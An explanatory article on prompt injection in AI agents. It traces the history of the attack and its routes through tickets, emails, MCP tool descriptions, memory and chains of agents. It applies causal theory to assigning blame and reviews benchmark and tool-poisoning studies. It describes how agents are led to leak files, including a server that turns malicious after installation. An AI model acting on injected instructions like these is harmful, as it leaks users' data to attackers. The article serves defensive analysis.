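# Prompt injection and the problem of tracing an AI agent's harmful output to one stage

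## How an agent works and how outside text becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in reply to text. The attacker puts an instruction in text the model reads, and the model follows it as if it came from the people the software serves. In a chatbot, the result may be a rude or false answer. The damage can be much worse in an agent, which is an LLM inside a program that lets it use tools to act toward a goal over several steps. An agent that reads email, looks up customer records and sends messages can leak a file because of one paragraph in a stranger's email.

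When that happens, several parts of the system have usually contributed: the text, the software that fetched it, the model that acted on it, a filter that let the action through, and the mail service that carried it out. Different companies often supply these parts, and they often disagree about which part failed. Tracing the harm to one part starts with knowing what each part does and who controls it.

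The attack got its name in September 2022. Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence that contained an order to drop the translation and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt. The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection. A Twitter user had already used the phrase that May, and Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI the same month. Within a week of Willison's proposal, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and users quickly took it over. Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat many other exploits but had no idea how to beat this one reliably. In these cases the attacker wrote to the model directly.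 Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker can instead plant instructions in material that a system later retrieves. They demonstrated the method on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications of their own. Willison credits them with the term "indirect prompt injection".

### The stages of an agent

A language model only produces text. In an agent, surrounding software called the framework acts on that text. At each step, the framework assembles the model's context, which is everything the model receives: standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. If the model's output contains a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as sending an email, the framework runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then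 generates again, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer.

The model provider trained the model and supplies access to it. The operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent, writes its standing instructions and decides which tools it gets. An outside text passes through six stages before it has an effect.

| Stage | What happens there | Who usually controls it |
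|---|---|---|
| Source | A web page, email, ticket or file holds the text | Its author, who may be anyone |
| Retrieval | The agent fetches the text, or a tool returns it | The operator, who chose what the agent may read, and the tool's developer |
| Context | The framework joins the text to everything else the model will receive | The framework's developer |
| Model decision | The model generates an answer or a tool call | The model provider, through training, and the operator, through instructions |
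| Filter | A guardrail filter, a separate classifier or rule set, checks the text and blocks what it flags | The operator, or a vendor whose filter the operator uses |
| Execution | A downstream component, such as a mail service or another agent, acts on the output | The component's developer, and the operator who gave the agent access to it |

The order can vary a little. Operators can also put a filter in front of the model, where it checks incoming text.

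Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. By May 2026 it had become the de facto standard for connecting AI services, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). *Architecture* (2026), a page of the protocol's July 2026 specification, describes how hosts, clients and servers divide the work. The host is the application that contains the agent. It gathers the context, sets security policy and handles the user's consent. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or over the internet. The host creates one client for each server, and that client communicates only with that server.

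In the Model Context Protocol (*Tools*, 2026), the client requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments the tool accepts. After the model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server and passes the result to the model. So the server's developer writes text that reaches the model in both the description and the result.

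Much less information flows in the other direction, to the server. A server receives only the context it needs and cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The protocol's July 2026 revision also dropped sessions, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement explains, so each request is now self-contained. These limits keep private conversations away from tool developers, but they also mean that the developer of a mail tool, asked afterwards why a message was sent, may have nothing to examine except the request to send it.

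A person could catch a bad tool call before it runs. The specification recommends, but does not require, that someone always be able to deny a call and that clients show the user a tool's inputs beforehand to prevent data leaks. The protocol does not prescribe how to involve the user, and the NSA notes that some implementations cannot encode an approval step.

### One sequence of tokens

The framework joins the model's instructions and the material it has to read into one text, which software splits into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model predicts the next token, appends it and repeats. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, an account of a 2026 review by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), identifies the root cause: the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text form a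 single stream, and nothing reliably marks which tokens are commands and which are data.

Frameworks add labels, such as tags around a retrieved document, and providers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, grants that such measures make an attack harder. But he objects that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. The tags are more tokens in the same sequence, and the model can still follow instructions in the tagged document.

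Engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, and the comparison helps up to a point. Programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL. If the site expects a name to look up, a visitor can instead enter a quotation mark followed by a command. The quotation mark ends the name early, and the database runs the command. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, where the program sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's input separately. SQL has a formal grammar, so the database's parser can determine which part is the command, and no input can change that.

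Willison at first hoped for the same fix, an interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with two slots, and that text in the data slot could still take it over. Meanwhile, Goodside had tried warning the model that the text might contain tricks, but GPT-3 printed the taunt anyway. Goodside then put the text in quotation marks inside a fixed format, which looked promising until Brian Mastenbrook found an attack that appeared to get past it. By April 2023, Willison thought separate slots would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to make work on current architectures. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed the way SQL injection can be.

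These arguments are about what can be guaranteed, and a well-trained model may still ignore most of the injected instructions it reads. But they change what an investigator can hope to find. After an SQL injection, an investigator can usually find a line of code that pasted a visitor's input into a query, and a programmer who could have used a well-known fix. An agent's framework pastes outside text into the context in normal operation, so every agent has the equivalent line, including agents that have never leaked anything.

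### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory, and staff gave it permission to write there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

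Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the system, and had no way to state which one it was using. He could not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, because it had been correct until somebody added the permission. Having the compiler check for the billing file by name would have helped little, since the directory held other sensitive files and would get more. Hardy instead proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The compiler would write debugging output with whatever capability the user supplied, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

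An email agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the operator's authority to read records and send messages, and it takes in text from people who lack that authority. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because, he argues, engineers can fix a classic confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and impact with an LLM. What remains of Hardy's remedy therefore has to be applied outside the model, as fixed limits on what the agent can do. David C cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's text keeps only that party's privileges. Under this rule, an agent reading mail from strangers would lose every tool the operator would not give a stranger, and much of its usefulness as a result.

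### Direct and indirect injection, and the ways in

In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and types the instruction to the model, as Goodside did. In an indirect injection, the attacker places the instruction in content the agent reads, and the user may not know about it. Some cases fall in between. Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which a website slips an instruction into text that a visitor copies. When the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT, they deliver an injection that someone else wrote.

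Web pages were the first route that drew attention. Bing Chat's sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, and Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on the page affected the model even when a human reader could not see them. The attacker has to wait for someone to retrieve the page, but can use search-engine tricks to push it up the results. Attackers can reach models that complete code in the same way, through public code repositories.

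With email, the attacker chooses the victim and sends the text. The same is true of support tickets, calendar invitations and job applications. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant who adds a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Operators can hardly close this route, because the agent's job is to read what strangers send.

MCP adds routes through the tools themselves. A tool's description can enter the context before the agent has called anything. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already had a trusted WhatsApp tool. The server's tool descriptions steered the agent into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. To hide the attack, the server presented a harmless instruction at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use,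 so a user who inspected the tool when installing it would have found nothing wrong. Servers can also attach annotations to a tool, such as a hint that it only reads data, but the standard's maintainers point out on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that an untrusted server can claim to be read-only and delete files anyway. Tool results carry the same risk as descriptions, as do error messages, which the specification encourages clients to pass to the model so that it can correct a failed call.

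Stored memory can delay an injection's effect. Greshake and colleagues note that a model could copy an injection into its own memory, where it would persist across sessions, or into a memory that several applications share. The harmful act may then come in a later conversation that contains no outside content. Injections can also arrive in messages from other agents, because one agent's output is often the next agent's input. According to the NSA paper, agents have produced output that downstream agents may read as a prompt, which lets an injection pass along a chain of agents that never saw the original source.

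Attackers can also split an injection into two parts. The first is a short instruction to fetch a longer, harmful instruction from elsewhere, or to run a program that outputs it. The text that specifies the harm is then separate from the text that first entered the context, and may be on a different server.

### What comes out

Some harmful output is text for a person to read. An injection can make a model summarise a document falsely, leave out a source or recommend a fraudulent website. Such output does harm only after a person decides to believe it, although Greshake and colleagues warn that people tend to rely too heavily on confident answers.

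A tool call removes that human decision unless the operator has restored it. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports the view of Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, that the practical danger has moved from bad answers to chains of real actions. How much harm a tool call can do depends on what else the agent has access to. Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Any one of these may be harmless alone. The Model Context Protocol maintainers write that "the risk profile is a property of the session", since users routinely combine tools from several servers, so it is hard to call any single tool the dangerous one. Fogel adds that the trifecta is a rule of thumb, and that researchers have shown attacks that work with only two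 of the three.

The model's output can also be ordinary text that another system treats as a command. The trading agent Bankr, for example, acted on a post by the chatbot Grok. In such cases, the first agent makes no tool call, and its log contains only a reply or a post. Greshake and colleagues foresaw a self-spreading version, in which an email assistant reads an injection and copies it into the messages it sends, where each recipient's assistant reads it.

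### A support ticket

A hypothetical software company uses an agent to handle customer support. The company is the operator. It rents the model from a model provider, uses a framework and a filter from two other firms, and connects a mail tool through MCP. It gives the agent standing instructions to resolve tickets quickly and to email customers the documents they need.

Suppose a company's agent reads a support ticket, which anyone with a web browser could have submitted. Most of the ticket is a complaint about an invoice, but one paragraph, worded like a note from the company's staff, contains a request to send a customer file to an address outside the company. This is an indirect injection because the request reaches the agent through text it reads while working for the company.

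The ticket system stores the text like any other ticket. The agent fetches it, and the framework adds it to the context below the company's instructions. The model generates two tool calls, one to open the customer file and one to email it to the address in the ticket. The filter checks the outgoing message, which looks like a routine support email with an attachment, and passes it. The mail tool receives a well-formed request from a client the company has authorised. The company never switched on an approval step, so no employee sees the message before it leaves.

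Whoever wrote the ticket had no access to the file or the mail tool. The company had given one agent access to customer records, strangers' tickets and outbound email, all three parts of the trifecta. The model followed an instruction that its provider would say it should have ignored. The filter's vendor can answer that nothing in the email looked unusual. The mail tool's developer never saw the ticket and can fairly say that the tool sent what an authorised client requested.

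## What it means to trace an output to one stage

The companies in the support-ticket example can all be right, because they are answering different questions. Investigators want to know which text caused the email, which component could have stopped it, who wrote the injection, and who is accountable for the harm, and these questions are easily confused.

An investigator could test which text caused the email by deleting the paragraph from the ticket, running the agent again and seeing whether it still sends the file. Several components might have been able to stop the email, and an investigator would identify them by examining the system's design. Finding out who wrote the injection requires evidence from outside the agent, such as records of the account that submitted the ticket, because the agent's log may contain the whole paragraph without identifying its author. Deciding who must answer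 for the harm means judging the parties' duties, based on contracts, law and what each party could have foreseen.

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. If the company's security team had planted the paragraph as a test, the same text would have caused the same email, but there would have been no attacker.

Even the design question is complicated, because a component can stop an attack it cannot detect. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. If so, the mail tool could not have recognised the injection. It would still have blocked this email, whatever the ticket contained, if it had refused every address missing from the company's customer list.

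### The but-for test

The usual test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, trace the idea back at least to David Hume in 1748.

In the support ticket example, the agent would have dealt with the invoice complaint and sent no file if the ticket had not contained the paragraph. It also would have sent no file if it had never fetched the ticket, if the model had ignored the paragraph, if the filter had blocked the message, or if the agent had lacked permission to send mail outside the company. Any one of these changes would have been enough, so all five conditions pass the test as causes, and the output can't be traced to a single stage this way.

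This can be put as an equation. Let T, R, M, F and P stand for those five conditions, each with the value 1 if it held and 0 if it did not, and let E be 1 if the email leaves. Then

E = min(T, R, M, F, P)

so E is 1 only when all five are 1. Equations like this are called structural equations. They run in one direction: changing T changes E, but stopping the email some other way does not remove the paragraph from the ticket.

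The number five depends on which conditions are included. An approval step that the company never switched on would be a sixth, and the agent's access to customer files a seventh. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, conclude that this freedom makes judgements of actual causation subjective. If a vendor's incident report never mentions its filter, it leaves out F, and nobody can work out from the report that the filter's miss was a cause. Once the parties agree on the conditions, though, the equation is a factual matter that they can test by changing one condition and running the system again.

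### Two poisoned tickets

The but-for test is known to fail when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. Suppose two strangers submit tickets containing the same request for the same file, and the agent reads both and sends one email. The agent would still have sent the email if either ticket had been missing, so the test does not count either one as a cause. Yet the agent would have sent nothing if both had been missing.

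The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual causation" in *Causes and Explanations* that handles such cases. It has three conditions:

- The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
- There is some way of setting other facts under which the outcome depends on the supposed cause. A further restriction rules out settings that would create a dependence where no real causal process existed.
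- The supposed cause contains nothing superfluous. "The ticket and the rain that morning" does not count if the ticket is enough.

We can test whether the first ticket is a cause by supposing that the second is absent. The agent then sends the email if the first ticket is present and doesn't send it otherwise, so the first ticket is a cause. By the same reasoning, the second ticket is also a cause.

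Halpern (2015) later changed the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, so that an investigator may hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. The second ticket was there, so the investigator cannot set it aside while testing the first. Only removing both tickets stops the email, so the pair is the cause and each ticket is "part of a cause". Halpern acknowledges having no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and instead tries to show that a definition is useful. All the versions agree when there is only one ticket, because a but-for cause is a cause under each of them.

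When either of two tickets would have led to the same email, timing can show which one caused it. Suppose the agent reads the first ticket in the morning and emails the file. In the afternoon it reads the second, finds that the file has already gone, and does nothing. Under the but-for test, the first ticket is still not a cause, because the second would have led to the same email later. Most people would say that the first ticket caused the email. Halpern's version gives that result too. If we hold fixed the fact that the agent sent nothing after reading the second ticket, and remove the first, no email goes out. But an investigator can only reach this result with a record of what the agent did after each ticket, because a log that only lists both tickets as present doesn't show which one the agent acted on.

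### Degree of responsibility

These definitions sort conditions into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number, the degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An element's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that element. An element that is not a cause has degree 0. The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the winner wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6.

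When the agent reads two poisoned tickets together, neither is decisive until the other is removed. Because that takes one change, each ticket has a degree of 1/2. With the original single ticket, all five joint conditions are already decisive, so each has a degree of 1. The measure therefore does not rank them, and an investigator cannot use it to decide whether to start with the model or the filter. The five degrees also are not shares of the blame, because they add up to 5 rather than 1.

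The measure also gives an odd result when an attacker submits ten copies of the ticket. Each copy's degree falls to 1/10, while the mail permission's degree stays at 1, because removing the permission would still stop the email. Since the degree measures how much backup a cause had, it should not be read as a measure of wrongdoing.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected before acting, given what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the rest have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. The calculation can also use what a party should have known. A doctor unaware of a drug's documented side effects has no blame given the doctor's own beliefs, but may have a lot given what a competent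 doctor would have believed.

This distinguishes the parties in the ticket case better. If the company thought there was a 1% chance of such a leak when it gave the agent permission to send mail, its blame is 0.01, because the permission is decisive whenever the leak happens. If a reviewer decides that the company should have known the chance was 20%, its blame is 0.2. The dispute is then about what the company should have known, which no log of the agent's actions can settle. Chockler and Halpern also leave out a party's intentions and alternatives, though they think moral responsibility requires both.

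### What people expect of a component

In practice, people usually name one cause rather than five. Halpern and Hitchcock attribute this to what people regard as normal. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen, including laws, company policies and the way a machine ought to work.

In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and B. Fraser, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and there are no pens left. Both people's actions were necessary for the problem. Asked how much they agreed that each person had caused it, on a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave average ratings of 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. Other researchers repeated the experiment on a scale from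 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, with 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that the professor was allowed to take a pen, the ratings were 3.0 and 3.53.

Halpern and Hitchcock build this into the definition of a cause. To show that a condition was a cause, an investigator describes a world in which the condition is different and the harm does not happen. Halpern and Hitchcock also require this world to be at least as normal as the real one. If several conditions qualify, people prefer the one whose alternative world is most normal. A room without oxygen would be very abnormal, so people say a match caused a fire and do not mention the oxygen. In a laboratory chamber that normally has no oxygen, people would name the oxygen.

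The support company and its model provider can agree about every event in the log and every structural equation and still name different causes, because they may differ about what is normal. The company expects a support agent to be able to send mail, and expects a model to ignore orders from strangers. It therefore considers a world where the model ignored the paragraph more normal than one where the agent couldn't send mail, and names the model's compliance as the cause. The provider may think, as David C does, that any language model can be fooled in this way. It would then treat the model's compliance as a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire. The unusual thing for the provider is that somebody gave one agent access to customer files, strangers' tickets and outgoing mail, so it names that permission as the cause.

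The filter's miss raises a further difficulty because it is a failure to act. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a case in which a neighbour does not water a homeowner's flowers during a hot spell and the flowers die. Some philosophers hold that a failure to act is never a cause, some that it always can be, and some that it is a lesser kind of cause. Sarah McGrath thinks the answer depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. On her view, the filter's miss is a cause if the vendor sold the filter to catch such messages, but may not be one if it was sold only to catch abusive language.

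Some expectations are better founded than others, and the parties can argue about them. An expectation is also useful only if it was definite before the incident. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule like "don't cause problems" doesn't help, because nobody can tell who broke it until they know who caused the problem. "The model must not leak files" has the same defect, so a more useful rule is "The model must not act on instructions found in tickets", which an investigator can check against the log.

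John Stuart Mill made an old objection to this, that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and we have no right to call any one of them the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock agree that the conditions have equal status in the structural equations. But they think picking out one cause has a purpose, and cite an argument by Hitchcock and Knobe that it helps people find the right thing to fix. That is a reasonable purpose for an incident review, but it means that a company naming "the cause" is partly saying who ought to change something, and the company has an interest in naming someone else.

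### An injection in the log

In the example so far, the agent would have sent nothing without the injection. An investigator usually cannot be sure of this, because a model can give different outputs on different runs, and an agent can send a file to the wrong person with no attacker involved. An injection in the log shows that the model received it, but the same harm might have happened without it.

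*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the quantity an investigator wants here, the probability of necessity. This is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the injection, given that the injection was present and the harm did occur.

Suppose tests show that an agent takes a harmful action in 8% of runs with an injection and 5% of runs without it. Out of 1,000 runs with the injection, 80 end in harm, and about 50 would have done so anyway. The injection accounts for the other 30. Its excess share is

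(8 − 5) / 8 = 0.375, or 37.5%

So although the injection is in the log of all 80 harmful runs, any given one of them would more likely than not have ended in harm without it. How often an attack works is also different from how likely it is to have caused a particular harm. If the rates are instead 20% with the injection and 0.1% without it, the excess share is (20 − 0.1) / 20, or 99.5%. The injection then fails four times out of five, but when harm does occur, the injection is almost certainly the cause.

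Tian and Pearl show that the excess share equals the probability of necessity if two assumptions hold. First, there is no confounding, meaning that runs with and without the injection do not differ in any other way that affects the harm. Second, the injection never prevents a harm that would have happened without it.

Confounding is a concern with logs from a working system. Attackers may choose agents with loose permissions, which would make more harmful mistakes even without an injection. An investigator who compared them with better-protected agents would wrongly blame the injection for some of those mistakes. Inserting the injection into randomly chosen test runs avoids this problem. *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure* (2018) likewise describes the no-confounding assumption as reasonable for randomised studies and weak for observational ones.

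But a randomised test can mislead too, if the case under investigation is unlike the average test run. Tian and Pearl give an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients who received the drug died, against 14 of 1,000 who did not. The two extra deaths are only 12.5% of the 16. Among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who did not. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. The non-users already account for all 28, so the two users who died would have survived without the drug, and their probability of necessity is 100%. An investigator who tests an injection on random tickets faces the same problem if attackers put their injections in tickets of a particular kind.

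The assumption about prevention can also fail. The model might detect a clumsy injection and refuse to send anything, including a file it would otherwise have sent to the wrong person. If that can happen, the excess share is only a minimum. At 8% and 5%, the true figure could be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%. It would be 100% if the injection caused every harm that occurred and prevented every harm that would have occurred without it. According to *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026), later researchers have narrowed such ranges by using more information about each case, including what happened between the cause and the outcome.

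Randomness in the model itself is a further complication, because Tian and Pearl's calculation treats each run as having a fixed outcome with the injection and a fixed outcome without it, even if nobody knows what they are. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies cases where chance remains after every other factor has been fixed. If there are also no hidden factors, the probability of necessity is the chance that a run without the injection is harmless. If 8% of runs with the injection and 5% of runs without it are harmful, that probability is 95%.

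| Harm with injection | Harm without | Excess share | Range if the injection may also prevent harm | Pure chance, no hidden factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 37.5% | 37.5% to 100% | 95% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% to 100% | 99.9% |
| 5.1% | 5% | 2% | 2% to 100% | 95% |

All the columns assume no confounding. In the bottom row, an injection that barely changes the rate of harm gets the same 95% as one that raises it to 8%, because a fresh run without either injection would probably have been harmless. The 95% therefore describes what would happen if the agent were run again, and reflects little of how much the injection contributed. When harm is very rare without the injection, as in the middle row, the choice of method hardly matters.

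The rates themselves are estimates. With only 100 runs of each kind, a difference between 8 and 5 harmful runs could easily be chance.

Tian and Pearl warn that the probability of necessity is too crude for processes with several stages, where the steps between cause and effect also matter. In the ticket example, one such step is the choice of address. The agent might send some customer file to some wrong address in 5% of ordinary runs, but it would almost never send this file to this address unless it had read the address somewhere. If the address appears only in the injected paragraph, an investigator can define the harm as emails to that address. The rate without the injection then falls to nearly zero, and the excess share rises to nearly 100%. If an injection makes an agent delete a record or write a false summary, the output may contain no such identifying detail, and the investigator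 then has only the general rates.

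## Controlled experiments on agents that read injected instructions

Those general rates come from experiments in which researchers plant an injection and count how often an agent obeys it. They build a small simulated office or shop, give the agent tools and an ordinary job, and put an instruction in something it will read during the job. Because they wrote and placed the instruction, they know where it is and what the agent would do if it complied.

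Each run gets two scores. Task completion, which researchers often call utility, records whether the agent finished the user's job. Attack success records whether it followed the planted instruction. An agent can do both in one run. In the support-ticket example, it could complete the task by resolving the invoice complaint and also carry out the attack by emailing the file.

The attack success rate is misleading on its own, because an agent that does nothing carries out no attacks. The defence CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside text. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with four models, and the agents carried out none of the attacks but finished none of the jobs. With no defence, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o finished 55.5% of its jobs while under attack and carried out 37.8% of the attacks.

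### From InjecAgent to AgentDyn

Qiusi Zhan and colleagues published InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases, in 2024. GPT-4 followed the injected instruction in 24% of them, according to *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026). In each case the agent has about two tools and takes only one step, so the injection cannot interrupt a longer task.

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, has agents carry out complete tasks in simulated settings such as email, banking and travel booking. A typical task takes three or four steps, with about 20 tools available. AgentDojo became a standard test for defences. *StepGuard* (2026), for instance, uses it to test a guard model that checks each tool call before it runs.

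Several defences scored almost perfectly on AgentDojo, but Li and colleagues argue that the benchmark made this too easy. In 91 of its 97 tasks, an agent could plan every step from the user's request alone. A defence could therefore look secure by holding the agent to its first plan, without being tested on what happens when a plan has to change. The simulated emails and web pages also rarely contained legitimate instructions, so a defence could ignore every instruction in outside text with almost no loss in performance.

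AgentDyn removes both shortcuts. Its 60 user tasks cover shopping, everyday errands and work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Every task forces the agent to change its plan and includes at least one outside instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a request to log in before paying. Li and colleagues paired these tasks with 28 injected goals to make 560 cases, which average seven steps and 33 tools. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the tasks, classifies only 18 of the 60 user requests as fully specified. In the other 42, the agent has to work out an action or a detail for itself.

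Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injections, did worse on AgentDyn's harder tasks. It carried out 9.0% of attacks there, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo, and the share of jobs it finished under attack fell from about 80% to 53%.

The helpful instructions also matter when investigating an incident, because an agent that obeys text on a web page may be doing its job. An investigator has to explain why the agent should have distrusted this particular text. Li and colleagues think the text's location often helps to settle this, since the official part of a page deserves more trust than a customer review. They criticise AgentDojo for putting an injection in the main text of a website whose owner is harmless, because a defence then cannot distinguish it from text the owner intended. AgentDyn puts web-page injections in an advertising banner, where an outsider could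 plausibly buy space.

### One model in twelve frameworks

These benchmarks treat the agent as a single unit. If the agent doesn't carry out an injection, the score doesn't show whether the model ignored the text or the framework prevented the action. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) separated these possibilities by running the same models in different frameworks.

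In a November 2026 study, two researchers from the software company Dynatrace put injections in the material an MCP server supplies, mostly in tool descriptions. They tested 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios in every combination, for a total of 9,720 "cells". One of the 12 frameworks was a baseline that used OpenAI's programming interface with no framework on top. In each cell, the agent received an ordinary request and had access to two servers, one with legitimate file and web tools and one with the poisoned tools. The agent could also read a folder containing a made-up secret.

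Earlier MCP benchmarks counted an attack as successful if the model produced the requested tool call. Shaikh and Montaruli executed the tool calls and set up a web server that stood in for the attacker's and logged every request it received. They counted 2,113 successes and classified each by the strongest evidence for it.

| Strongest evidence of success | Cells | Share of successes | Share of all scored cells |
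|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent off a tool call that served the attacker | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| The attacker's web server received a request, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The attacker's web server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The overall success rate of 22.9% covers only the 9,215 cells that produced a verdict. The other 505 cells ended in an error or never ran.

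The secret reached the attacker's web server in only 2.8% of scored cells, but the experiment's design kept that figure low. In 1,067 of the 1,371 cells in the top row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that the researchers had built to record the call without sending anything on. A real attacker would have built a tool that sent the data on. In another 290 cells, the agent only read the planted file. Agents sometimes open files for reasons unrelated to an injection, and the study had no runs without an injection to measure how often this happens. Without those 290 cells, the overall rate would be about 20%.

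### Where the resistance was

Swapping one component while keeping the rest is a counterfactual test, like deleting the paragraph from the ticket. With the same set of models, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 frameworks, including the bare OpenAI interface at 25.3%. These rates should have differed more if the frameworks were stopping the attacks. Changing the model made far more difference. The rate was 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 12.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found nothing in it that checked tool descriptions for instructions. They concluded that all the resistance they observed came from the models.

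Anthropic's newer models resisted far more attacks than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2, carrying out 43.7% of attacks compared with 21.6%.

The close agreement between frameworks is partly an effect of averaging. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar frameworks, and the median spread for a model was 10.2 points. These differences largely cancelled out when the researchers pooled the models. An investigator studying one incident is dealing with one model in one framework, so they can't assume that the framework made no difference.

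Three frameworks stood out. One was Pydantic AI, where attacks succeeded in 16.6% of cells because it does not load two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios, the malicious server had copied the name of a legitimate tool, so Pydantic AI stopped with an error and the model never received the injection. Without the 250 cells affected by this error, the attacks succeeded in 123 of 492 cells, or 25%, about the same as in the other frameworks.

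Some of those other frameworks might have stopped the same attacks. For five of them, including LangChain, the most downloaded, Shaikh and Montaruli wrote connecting code that merged the two lists of tools and kept the malicious version when names clashed. They did this because the frameworks' own adapters would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools. The similar rates therefore partly reflect their choice.

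AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, and the attacker's web server never received a request from it. The models generated malicious calls, but the part of AG2 that runs tools rarely completed them. This doesn't fit the claim that all resistance came from the models. However, AG2 prevented the leak by accident, and Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing it for security on this basis.

The third exception, smolagents, was worse than the rest at 34.4%. It shows the model its tools as Python code instead of the usual structured definitions. The researchers think what models learn about resisting injections in structured definitions carries over poorly to code.

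"The model" is also an imprecise term in these results, because researchers outside a model provider see only what its interface returns. In 68 cells with Fable 5, the provider's content filter refused the request before the model produced anything. Shaikh and Montaruli excluded these cells as errors, but an operator who saw only a refusal could easily have attributed it to the model.

Between two runs of the whole experiment, the overall rate changed by 0.1 percentage points, but the verdict changed in 6.5% of cells. An investigator who replays an incident once may therefore get a different result from the original, even if the system hasn't changed.

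### What the agent tells its user

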